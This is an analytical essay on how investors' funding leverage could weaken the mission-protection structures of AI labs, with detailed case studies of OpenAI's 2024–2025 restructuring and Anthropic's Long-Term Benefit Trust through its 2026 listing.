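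A lab could make its kill switch harder to use in a crisis. It could exclude votes from shares issued in the previous two years and any votes investors gained from anti-dilution adjustments in that time. Investors would then still need 58% of the common stock to reach the 75% threshold. The lab could also require separate approval from holders of a majority of the common stock, or impose a delay of several months to give the mission directors time to look for other funding.

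These limits may lead investors to offer a lower price or refuse to invest, because they cannot quickly remove the mission body. A rescue investor could also withhold money until the lab repeals the limits. The mission body therefore needs a veto over changes to the kill switch, and it should get that veto while the lab still has other investors to choose from.

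## OpenAI and funding that depended on restructuring

Investors in OpenAI have already used a version of that tactic. In 2024 and 2025 they made billions of dollars of funding depend on a change to its mission structure, and OpenAI made the change. This is the clearest known case of investors using funding to change a lab's mission structure, although they got less than OpenAI first proposed. It happened during a boom rather than a rescue, with OpenAI's valuation rising from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025.

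### Investors without votes

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. The directors soon found that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the business and all its staff into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft eventually owned 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, according to Fried and Reiter, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control.

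Investors elected none of those directors. The directors' only obligation seems to have been to the mission of building safe *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI allowed only a minority of them to have a financial interest in the business, so most had no personal reason to care about profit.

The subsidiary also capped each investor's return at a set multiple of its investment, with the nonprofit getting the rest. If the cap were 20 times, an investor whose $1 billion stake grew to $50 billion would keep $20 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $30 billion. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

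Ordinary preferred stock gives its holders far more protection than this. Investors still put in billions, presumably because they expected OpenAI to become valuable enough to make even a capped return attractive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft heard only minutes beforehand. Microsoft and another investor, the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for his return, but neither could vote on it.

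Two days later Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. On November 20, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft too unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The board gave way on November 22.

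Preferred-stock terms played no part in this. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ nearly all of them. Investors needed only to give the staff somewhere else to work, and they did not need a charter right to do that.

The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, but three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat. Fried and Reiter presume that the new directors got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. A mission structure can therefore work very differently in practice even if its documents stay the same.

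### The round that could turn into debt

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could convert their investment into debt if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years.

The investors paid $6.6 billion for about 4.2% of the company. The table compares the value of that stake with the debt at three possible valuations, ignoring interest, later dilution and the profit cap.

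| OpenAI's value | Value of a 4.2% stake | Value of the debt, if OpenAI could repay it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $21 billion | $6.6 billion |
| $157 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| $50 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.6 billion |

If OpenAI did well, the threat to choose debt was not very credible, because investors would have given up about $14 billion by carrying it out. The threat would have been serious if OpenAI's value had fallen to $50 billion. Investors could then have tripled their claim by becoming lenders, and OpenAI would have owed $6.6 billion when it was least able to pay. Any new investor would also have ranked behind that debt.

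The term worked much like the redemption right at ThoughtWorks, except that OpenAI could cancel it by restructuring. It would therefore have put the most pressure on the nonprofit in a downturn. (The comparison is a little unfair to the investors. Without a restructuring, the cap would have limited what their stake could ever earn, so they had a reason to prefer debt even at a fairly high valuation.)

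In December 2024, two months after the round closed, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a PBC with no profit cap. The nonprofit would own a "significant" share of the new company but would no longer control it. The timing suggests that the investors' condition influenced the plan. But OpenAI's leaders also wanted "conventional equity", which would make later rounds easier to sell, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was due to investors' demands.

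### SoftBank's commitment

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, attached a more expensive condition. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, and planned for other investors to provide about $10 billion of that. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and $30 billion around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, the later payment would shrink to $10 billion and the total to $20 billion.

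The October 2024 investors could threaten to reclaim money that OpenAI had already received. SoftBank could withhold its next payment, which is easier than reclaiming money because it requires no repayment, lawsuit or spare cash at OpenAI. OpenAI would also probably plan its spending around the full $40 billion, and half of that would become harder to replace as the deadline approached.

Fried and Reiter think SoftBank's condition was at least part of the reason for the change to a PBC. OpenAI had announced its plan three months before the SoftBank deal, which complicates this explanation, but the condition made it very costly for OpenAI to abandon or delay the plan.

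How costly a missed deadline would have been depended on whether SoftBank would really have cut the payment. By October 2025, OpenAI's employees were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion. SoftBank had the right to buy at a valuation of $300 billion, so the $20 billion in question would have bought stock worth about $33 billion. That gain of about $13 billion would have given SoftBank a strong reason to grant an extension if OpenAI had missed the deadline by a few months. But buyers may have paid the higher price only because they expected the restructuring to go ahead.

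If OpenAI's value had instead fallen to $150 billion, the same $20 billion would have bought stock worth only $10 billion, and SoftBank might have welcomed an excuse not to pay. Both funding conditions would have been much more dangerous to the nonprofit in a falling market.

### What the attorneys general changed

The nonprofit's board was willing to give up control under the December 2024 plan, but state officials stopped it. Delaware's attorney general had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI did much of its business there. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the profit cap would still be removed.

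The two attorneys general cleared the revised plan in October 2025, and OpenAI announced the new structure on October 28. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. SoftBank completed its full investment by the end of the year, even though the Foundation kept control. This suggests that removing the cap mattered more to SoftBank than gaining votes.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 |
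|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone |
| Microsoft | 27% |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N carries a majority of the votes in elections for directors as long as the Foundation owns even one Class N share. The Foundation can therefore appoint every director, and no funding round can dilute that power. It can also veto any change to the company's stated public benefit, certain major transactions and sales of important assets.

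A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to take precautions or halt the release of a model, even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. Under the charter, the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security matters and may not weigh stockholders' returns. Directors cannot be held liable for following this rule. On other matters, the ordinary PBC balancing duty applies.

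The attorneys general let the plan proceed only if it included the Foundation's power to appoint directors, the safety rule and the committee's veto. They also required that most of the company's directors be independent of its management, and that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board. They said they expect the Foundation to use its appointment power to advance the mission, and they can apparently intervene if it doesn't.

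However, the two boards have mostly the same members. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, who ran the company that the Foundation was supposed to oversee. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board. When the company needs the Foundation's consent, nearly the same people make the request and decide whether to grant it.

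OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that he doubts the change matters much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. Musk's lawsuit, the other main attempt to hold OpenAI to its origins, has so far failed, with a federal jury finding against him in May 2026.

### What investors gained

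Investors got rid of the profit caps and now own shares in a corporation, which they can value and eventually sell on a stock exchange much like other shares. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for its 26% and the warrant. It is hard to judge whether that was a fair price, because the caps would have mattered only if OpenAI had been extraordinarily successful, and nobody knows how likely that was.

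Shareholders other than the Foundation also gained a limited power to remove directors. Holders of two-thirds of their votes can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, Microsoft owned 36% of the shares outside the Foundation, enough to block any removal by itself. The Foundation can also fill an empty seat immediately with anyone it likes. Fried and Reiter conclude that this power "appears to have little bite".

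Investors did not gain the right to elect any directors, sell the company over the Foundation's objection or overrule the safety committee. Their right to sue over the balance between profit and mission will also be hard to use until OpenAI goes public, because suing requires holding 2% of the shares, which would cost $25 billion at the company's latest valuation.

The funding conditions therefore changed who receives OpenAI's profits much more than who controls it. Investors did have leverage over the nonprofit's directors, who had been ready to concede both profits and control. If OpenAI had been an ordinary PBC with a friendly mission board and no charity above it, the December 2024 plan would probably have gone through.

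### OpenAI's finances in December 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. It was already leaning towards waiting until 2027 because of volatile markets and its unusual structure, according to *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's focus on safety.

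OpenAI tried to raise private money instead. *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) reported the original $30 billion target at the end of September. In October, people familiar with the talks described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue would lead the round. The terms then got worse for OpenAI.

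| 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| October 31 | Up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| Early November | About $11 billion raised | $1.25 trillion |
| Early December | Still seeking the rest of the $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) notes that OpenAI also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round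 as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI has since given investors more time to commit.

The reported complaints are mostly about money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the same reporting, in which investors object to OpenAI's opaque accounts and rapid spending. OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion last quarter, so the $11 billion it has raised would cover about ten weeks of losses at that rate. The cash may last longer, because operating losses can include non-cash costs such as employees' stock. In September, OpenAI told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them the month before.

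OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Brockman, its president, said in November that it would be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The valuation is still well above March's $852 billion, so none of this is a down round. But at the new price, OpenAI's newest investors would lose about a fifth of their money on paper if the stock market valued the company at $1 trillion next year. If any of them negotiated an IPO ratchet like the one at Square, they would also receive extra shares in such a listing.

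### A down round under the current rules

Suppose the listing fell through and OpenAI needed $100 billion, but the best offer valued it at only $300 billion before the new money. The new investor would own a quarter of the company. The Foundation would still appoint every director, but its stake, which the 2026 rounds have probably diluted to about 22%, would fall to about 17%. The value of that stake would drop from roughly $275 billion to $66 billion.

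Even a much bigger purchase would not change that. If an investor bought 60% of the company, it would have about 66% of the votes not held by the Foundation, just short of the two-thirds it needs to remove a director. With one other shareholder's support, it could remove a third of the board, but the Foundation could refill those seats the same day.

A rescue investor would therefore have to negotiate for control. The table shows how the rules that Fried and Reiter describe apply to several demands the investor might make. It leaves out any consents that existing investors can require under their own agreements.

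| Demand | Does the Foundation have to agree? | Do the attorneys general have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| New shares at a low price | Not directly, but the board it appoints does | Apparently not |
| A board seat for the investor's nominee | Yes | No, if most directors remain independent |
| A sale of the company or its main assets | Yes | Not in every case, but they can challenge the Foundation's decision |
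| A different public benefit | Yes | Probably, because their conditions assume the current one |
| A board that investors elect | Yes | Yes |
| An end to the mission-only rule on safety | Yes | Yes |
| An end to the safety committee's veto | Yes | Yes |

An investor could get favorable terms without asking the attorneys general for anything and with all the formal protections still in place. It could buy cheap shares with a senior preference, ask the Foundation to appoint two of the investor's nominees, and release its money in stages, so that OpenAI had to keep it satisfied to receive the rest.

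Investors might also press for an early product release. The charter forbids directors from considering profit in a safety decision, but it doesn't clearly forbid them from considering whether OpenAI will survive to pursue its mission. Kwon made roughly that argument in 2023. A director who accepted it could justify a risky release as serving the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that the real reason was money.

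If the only funding offer required the Foundation to give up control, the directors would have to persuade both attorneys general to allow it. The last negotiation took ten months from OpenAI's first announcement to approval. A company with three months of cash could not wait that long without a bridge loan, and the most likely lender would be the investor demanding the change.

The attorneys general would also be in a weaker position than in 2025. When they insisted on nonprofit control then, blocking the deal would have left the nonprofit in control of a thriving company. In a rescue, blocking the deal might lead to bankruptcy, which could wipe out the Foundation's stake and leave OpenAI's models with a buyer that had no duty to the mission.

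The attorneys general would therefore probably bargain, as they did in 2025, when they accepted the end of the profit cap but insisted that the Foundation keep control. They might let a rescue investor take most of the Foundation's financial stake if the Foundation kept its power to appoint directors. If the investor refused, they might settle for keeping only the safety committee and its veto. However, one negotiation during a boom is weak evidence for these predictions, and either attorney general could have been replaced by then by someone with different priorities.

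OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement before any emergency. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that such a request "wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation. He added that Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants.

OpenAI's trouble raising $20 billion only weakly supports this prediction, because the investors quoted in December blamed its spending and accounts, not the Foundation. A poor reception for the 2027 listing would be better evidence. Even then, it might be hard to tell how much the structure had lowered the price, and OpenAI's managers would have an obvious interest in blaming the structure rather than their own spending.

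## Anthropic's trust, its investors' power to amend it, and the 2026 listing

Anthropic has no parent charity, so no attorney general could have insisted that it keep its mission structure, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did with OpenAI. Its mission depends on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and on who can change it. While Anthropic was private, a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and a deep down round would have made that supermajority easier to assemble. After Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, outside investors no longer had enough votes to do this. Apparently, only the company's founders and employees can now overrule the trust.

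### The trust and its seats on the board

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust's purposes match the duties of Anthropic's directors, so its trustees weigh humanity's long-term benefit against stockholders' returns and the interests of other people the company affects, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has only its mission to consider. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's trustees therefore never have to disregard profit and could always put it first.

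The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which elects directors but has no claim on Anthropic's money. The trust's legal advisers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the number of directors it elects would grow in stages, each starting on a fixed date or once Anthropic had raised a set amount, whichever came first.

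| Stage | Latest start | Amount raised | Seats the trust could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | – | 1 of 5 |
| Second | May 2026 | $5 billion | 2 of 5 |
| Third | May 2027 | $6 billion | 3 of 5 |

Anthropic reached both amounts well ahead of the dates. It later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the trust.

The charter also prevented Anthropic from adding board seats until the trust's directors were outnumbered. Anthropic could not change the size of the board without the trust's consent unless the trust filled at least half of any new seats. Starting with four of seven seats, the trust would hold at least five of nine after two additions and at least six of eleven after four, so it would always keep its majority.

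Anthropic also had to give the trust five days' notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a majority of the votes or of a sufficiently capable model, but the trust could not veto them. Trustees who objected would have had five days to persuade the trust's directors to stop the deal, or to replace those directors. Fried and Reiter think the trust could remove its directors at any time, though the trust's documents may limit this. The notice requirement is workable protection if the trustees are alert and agree with each other, but a veto is safer because its holder can stop a deal by withholding consent.

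Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues and extreme events rather than supervise everyday business. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

### The 61% rule

The trust's four directors held 57% of the seven board seats, but a majority was not enough for some decisions. The charter let the investors' rights agreement, a private contract, list matters that needed either the preferred director's approval or the votes of 61% of the directors then in office. On the earlier board of five, the trust's three directors would have had 60%, one percentage point short.

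Fried and Reiter warn that the rule could in theory have let the trust's majority block major decisions but not make them. Nobody outside the company knew how many matters the agreement listed. If it covered new share issues, for example, the trust's directors could have rejected a rescue financing but not approved one on their own.

Fried and Reiter treat the rule as requiring the consent of at least one investor-appointed director, which makes it sound more favourable to outside investors than it was. Besides the trust's four directors, preferred holders elected one and common stockholders elected two. One of those two was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder. With his vote, the trust's directors would have had 71% of the votes, even if the investors' director objected. The rule therefore gave outside investors a veto only if both of the common stockholders' directors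 sided with them.

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 while preparing to list. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the new version omitted the 61% rule. The preferred director kept some influence over new shares, because issuing them without that director's approval could trigger anti-dilution adjustments in certain cases, such as a new employee stock plan.

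The same charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust directors and three others, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed. The trust had lost its working majority by leaving the seat empty, without any action by investors.

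Sources disagree about which directors the trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, among the trust's four directors as of April 2026, and count Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as a common stockholders' director. The later post by loops gives Daniela Amodei one of the common stockholders' seats and infers that the trust elected Liddell. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's majority included a founder who helped run the company, so it was less independent than a count of its seats would suggest.

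### Changing the trust's rights under the charter

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes a blog on AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. He published its rules for changing the trust's rights in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Such an amendment had to meet a test called the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could do in either of two ways:

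- a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock and a majority of the preferred stock's total votes
- at least 75% of all votes

Both ways excluded non-voting stock. The 75% threshold and the majorities listed for the first way applied until one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", when the 75% threshold rose to 85%. The charter defined the Final Phase-In Date as the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Stein-Perlman placed it in November 2024, so the 85% threshold applied from November 2025.

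A down round would have made it easier for outsiders to reach 85% of all votes. But a rescue investor can't outvote the founders or the Series A holders within their own groups, however many shares it buys. At most, it could dominate the vote of the preferred stock as a whole.

According to Stein-Perlman, under the 2024 charter stockholders also needed the approval of 75% of directors to change the trust's rights. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree.

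Even that might not have been enough. Stein-Perlman's tentative reading was that Class T would exist until the trust agreed to convert it, and that Anthropic could not weaken its rights in the meantime, though he thought this sounded too strong to be right. But the 2026 post reads the September charter similarly: converting Class T into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. If both readings are correct, the charter's thresholds were an extra safeguard for the trust, and any power to override the trust must have come from a different document.

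### The unpublished trust agreement

The trust agreement, which governs the trust itself, was still private in early October 2026. In 2023 the trust's legal advisers described a "failsafe" that would let a supermajority of investors amend the trust. They said the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

Neither Anthropic nor the advisers gave the size of the supermajority. It may have been the charter's 75% and later 85%, since those figures also rose over time, but a private agreement could have used other figures or counted the votes differently. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the supermajority as unspecified.

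The trust also appears to have signed a private voting agreement with stockholders. The agreement could have required the trust to choose directors in a particular way, though there is no evidence that it did. If the trust had promised to let someone else choose, its right to elect a majority of the board would be worth much less.

Stein-Perlman had raised the main objection before he saw the charter. His earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could overrule, amend or abolish it, the trustees might never dare to use their powers. After reading the charter, he wrote that all his concerns still stood in some form, though he was mildly reassured to find nothing worse.

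He also had more practical complaints. Two of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the trust was slow to replace them. The notice rule applied only when half of the votes were about to change hands, and he would have preferred a threshold of about 2%. His worry is sensible because an investor could have built a large blocking stake, or most of an 85% coalition, through purchases too small to trigger notice.

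Critics of the "powerless" label replied that the trust had real power despite the legal and political limits on it. The trust could elect most of the board, and the company's leaders could not take that right away without the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman's side answered that the public facts were equally consistent with investors holding a threat over the trust that they never needed to carry out.

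Stein-Perlman dropped part of one objection. He had feared that large stockholders might use their right to enforce the trust's terms to control it, but someone independent told him that this right was normal for Delaware trusts and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

Both sides were arguing about a voting threshold that Anthropic could have published. A threshold of 85% of votes is a serious obstacle in a company with many holders. If the agreement set a much lower one, the trust would have been close to advisory. Fried and Reiter, who favour giving stockholders the power to amend the trust as a failsafe, expect later share sales to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block its use. A down round would dilute them faster.

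### How a down round could have weakened the trust

Suppose a group of stockholders who support the trust holds a fraction *b* of the votes, and overriding the trust takes 85%. The group can block the override as long as it has more than 15%. If Anthropic then sells new voting shares that make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged total, the group's share falls to *b* × (1 − *d*). Setting this equal to 0.15 gives the dilution at which it loses its block:

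*d* = 1 − 0.15/*b*

For a 75% threshold, 0.25 replaces 0.15.

| Group's votes before the round | Dilution that ends its block at 75% | Dilution that ends its block at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | It has no block | 25% |
| 30% | 17% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% | 63% |

Raising the threshold for amending the trust from 75% to 85% in November 2025 helped the trust a good deal, because a group with 30% of the votes could then be diluted three times as much before losing its power to block an amendment.

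The amount of money required depends on the share price. Selling a quarter of the enlarged company means raising a third of its pre-money value, and selling half means raising an amount equal to that value. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, investors would have had to put in about $322 billion to end a 20% holder's blocking power. If the value had fallen by 90%, $32 billion would have been enough, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its Series G round in February 2026. Any anti-dilution adjustment for earlier investors would have reduced the amount further.

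The founders were the most obvious group to defend the trust. According to figures cited by Fried and Reiter, each of the seven founders held a stake worth about $7 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, or 13% of the company between them. If a fifth of all stock had been non-voting, they would have had about 16% of the votes. That would have been enough to block an 85% vote by themselves, but they would have lost that power after 7% dilution. Anthropic sold about 8% of the company in its Series G, so even with a rising share price, the founders would have needed employees or early investors to vote with them.

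The trust could have kept its powers even after its supporters lost the votes to block an override on their own. If dilution had cut their stake from 30% to exactly 15%, an override would have needed every other vote. The new investor would have held half of the votes and still needed all of the remaining 35%, including those of holders who had joined for the mission or who disliked the rescue terms. At 60% dilution, the supporters would have held 12%, and the override could have passed even if holders of another 3% had refused to support it. A small further fall in price would therefore have mattered most once the supporters were already near 15%.

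The effect on the trust also depended on whether the new shares carried votes. If a cloud provider had rescued Anthropic by buying non-voting shares, the supporters' voting percentage would have stayed the same, however low the price. Selling non-voting shares at a low price could therefore have been safer for the trust than selling voting shares at a higher one.

### The listing and five classes of stock

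Anthropic avoided this test by listing when demand for its shares was high. It filed its offering document on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each in the IPO and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). These figures imply about 18 billion shares and a closing value of roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic probably split its stock about ten for one before the listing, in which case its last private investors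 had paid the equivalent of $59 a share.

The listing also replaced the terms on which investors had bought their shares. The listed company has five classes of stock, all of them common (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Preferred stock normally converts into common at a listing, so Anthropic's investors seem to have given up their liquidation preferences, their class votes and the board seat that preferred holders filled.

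| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other holders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
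| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. New shares cannot dilute that percentage. A founder could give away nearly all of their other stock and keep the same say over how the Class F share is voted. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock.

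Founder control of this kind is fairly common. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders share control with a trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that one can't add the two powers together as percentages of the same vote. The founders win general votes, the trust fills most of the board, and together they choose every director.

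Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock, which converts into voting Class A stock only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer then shares the 49.9% of votes held by the other Class A holders, and the founders keep their 50.1%. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, but because these shares carry no votes, they don't add to the votes in the mission's favour.

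### Who can overrule the trust now

The founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the offering document. This probably explains why employees received a special class of stock with no monetary value. Outside investors' votes matter much less than they did under the old failsafe.

The arithmetic supports that conclusion whatever the exact rule. Public holders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they cannot meet any threshold of half or more unless the founders join them. If the old 85% figure still applied, the founders' 50.1% would be more than three times what they needed for a block, and no share issue could reduce it. Gioino's article of June 2026 described Anthropic as selling a mission that Wall Street could veto, but the listing has largely removed that possibility.

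This makes the trust safer from investors but more dependent on insiders. Fried and Reiter valued the failsafe because it let investors remove trustees who harmed them. Investors have now bought $81.3 billion of stock without a comparable power of their own. That is some evidence that companies can raise money without offering investors such a failsafe, though people may accept almost any governance terms for shares they expect to rise.

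The founders created the trust and have strong reasons to keep it, but they might also find it inconvenient. If the directors chosen by the trustees tried to dismiss Dario Amodei or delay an important model, the founders could ask employees to help them change the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against a board charged with protecting the company's mission. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, but they would also hold stock whose price might depend on the outcome.

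The trustees may be less inclined to start such a fight than their mission suggests. When Anthropic filed, only one of the original five remained, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. That would make it better at spotting a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is dangerous.

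The founders' control has two weak points. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so a disagreement over a rescue could let public investors decide the result. Class F also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

After that, the trust would still elect most of the board, and Class A holders would presumably elect the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which would slow down a hostile buyer. Anthropic also requires directors to keep following the charter's public benefit provisions if Class T is lost or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Those provisions leave directors so much discretion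 that this protection is much weaker than the trust.

### A fall in the share price

A listed company can still have the equivalent of a down round. By the split-adjusted estimate above, Anthropic's shares would be worth less than its last private investors paid if they fell more than about 39% from their first-day close. Such a fall would no longer trigger the old anti-dilution terms, and it would matter to control only if Anthropic needed money.

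Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still had $131 billion of it. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but that came from revaluing notes as its stock rose. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months.

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If all of the money from the listing had gone to the company, it would have about $212 billion in cash, a little over a quarter of that. Existing holders sold some of the shares, so the company's actual cash is lower.

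The rest has to come from customers or new funding. As an illustration, if the commitments fell due evenly over eight years, they would come to $100 billion a year.

| Cash from the business available for computing each year | Years until $212 billion runs out |
|---|---|
| $0 | 2.1 |
| $25 billion | 2.8 |
| $50 billion | 4.2 |
| $75 billion | It lasts all eight years |

At the third quarter's pace, revenue would be about $67 billion a year before any other costs, so Anthropic needs to keep growing. It has been growing far faster than this example requires, but a slump in demand for AI would reduce its revenue and share price together, and the shortfall would appear just when new stock was hardest to sell.

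In the $50 billion case, Anthropic would be $188 billion short over the eight years. It could sell Class A shares to cover this.

| Share price | Fall from $97 | New shares needed | New holders' stake in the company | Votes of Class F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $97 | 0% | 1.9 billion | 10% | 50.1% |
| $48.50 | 50% | 3.9 billion | 18% | 50.1% |
| $19.40 | 80% | 9.7 billion | 35% | 50.1% |
| $9.70 | 90% | 19.4 billion | 52% | 50.1% |

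In the last row, new investors would own most of Anthropic but could still lose every vote, and the trust would keep its board majority. Anthropic's position was much weaker just before the listing, when a 90% fall from its last private valuation would have let new investors end a 20% holder's blocking power for $32 billion.

A takeover would face the same problem. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the votes, and a merger would also need approval from the board, on which the trust has a majority. Directors of an ordinary corporation may feel obliged to accept a high enough price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not have refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer merely because they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse a bid on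 those grounds because the company is a PBC. This freedom would be most useful after a fall in the share price, when a bid that looks generous would cost less.

But few investors would put in $188 billion on those terms if the shares had lost 90% of their value. They would ask for something better than Class A. Besides votes, they might want new preferred stock with a senior preference and its own vetoes, or the right to pay in stages. The founders could also use their votes to give investors' nominees up to three of the seven board seats without the trust's agreement, since the trust fills the other four.

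An investor who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade the founders and employees instead of assembling 85% of the stockholders. That could be easier or harder. Both groups would have lost most of their wealth on paper by then, and either could refuse. An investor could offer the employees new options at the lower price, as in the rescue of the imaginary lab. If the founders believed that Anthropic would otherwise fail and leave the frontier to less careful companies, they might sincerely agree for the sake of the mission.

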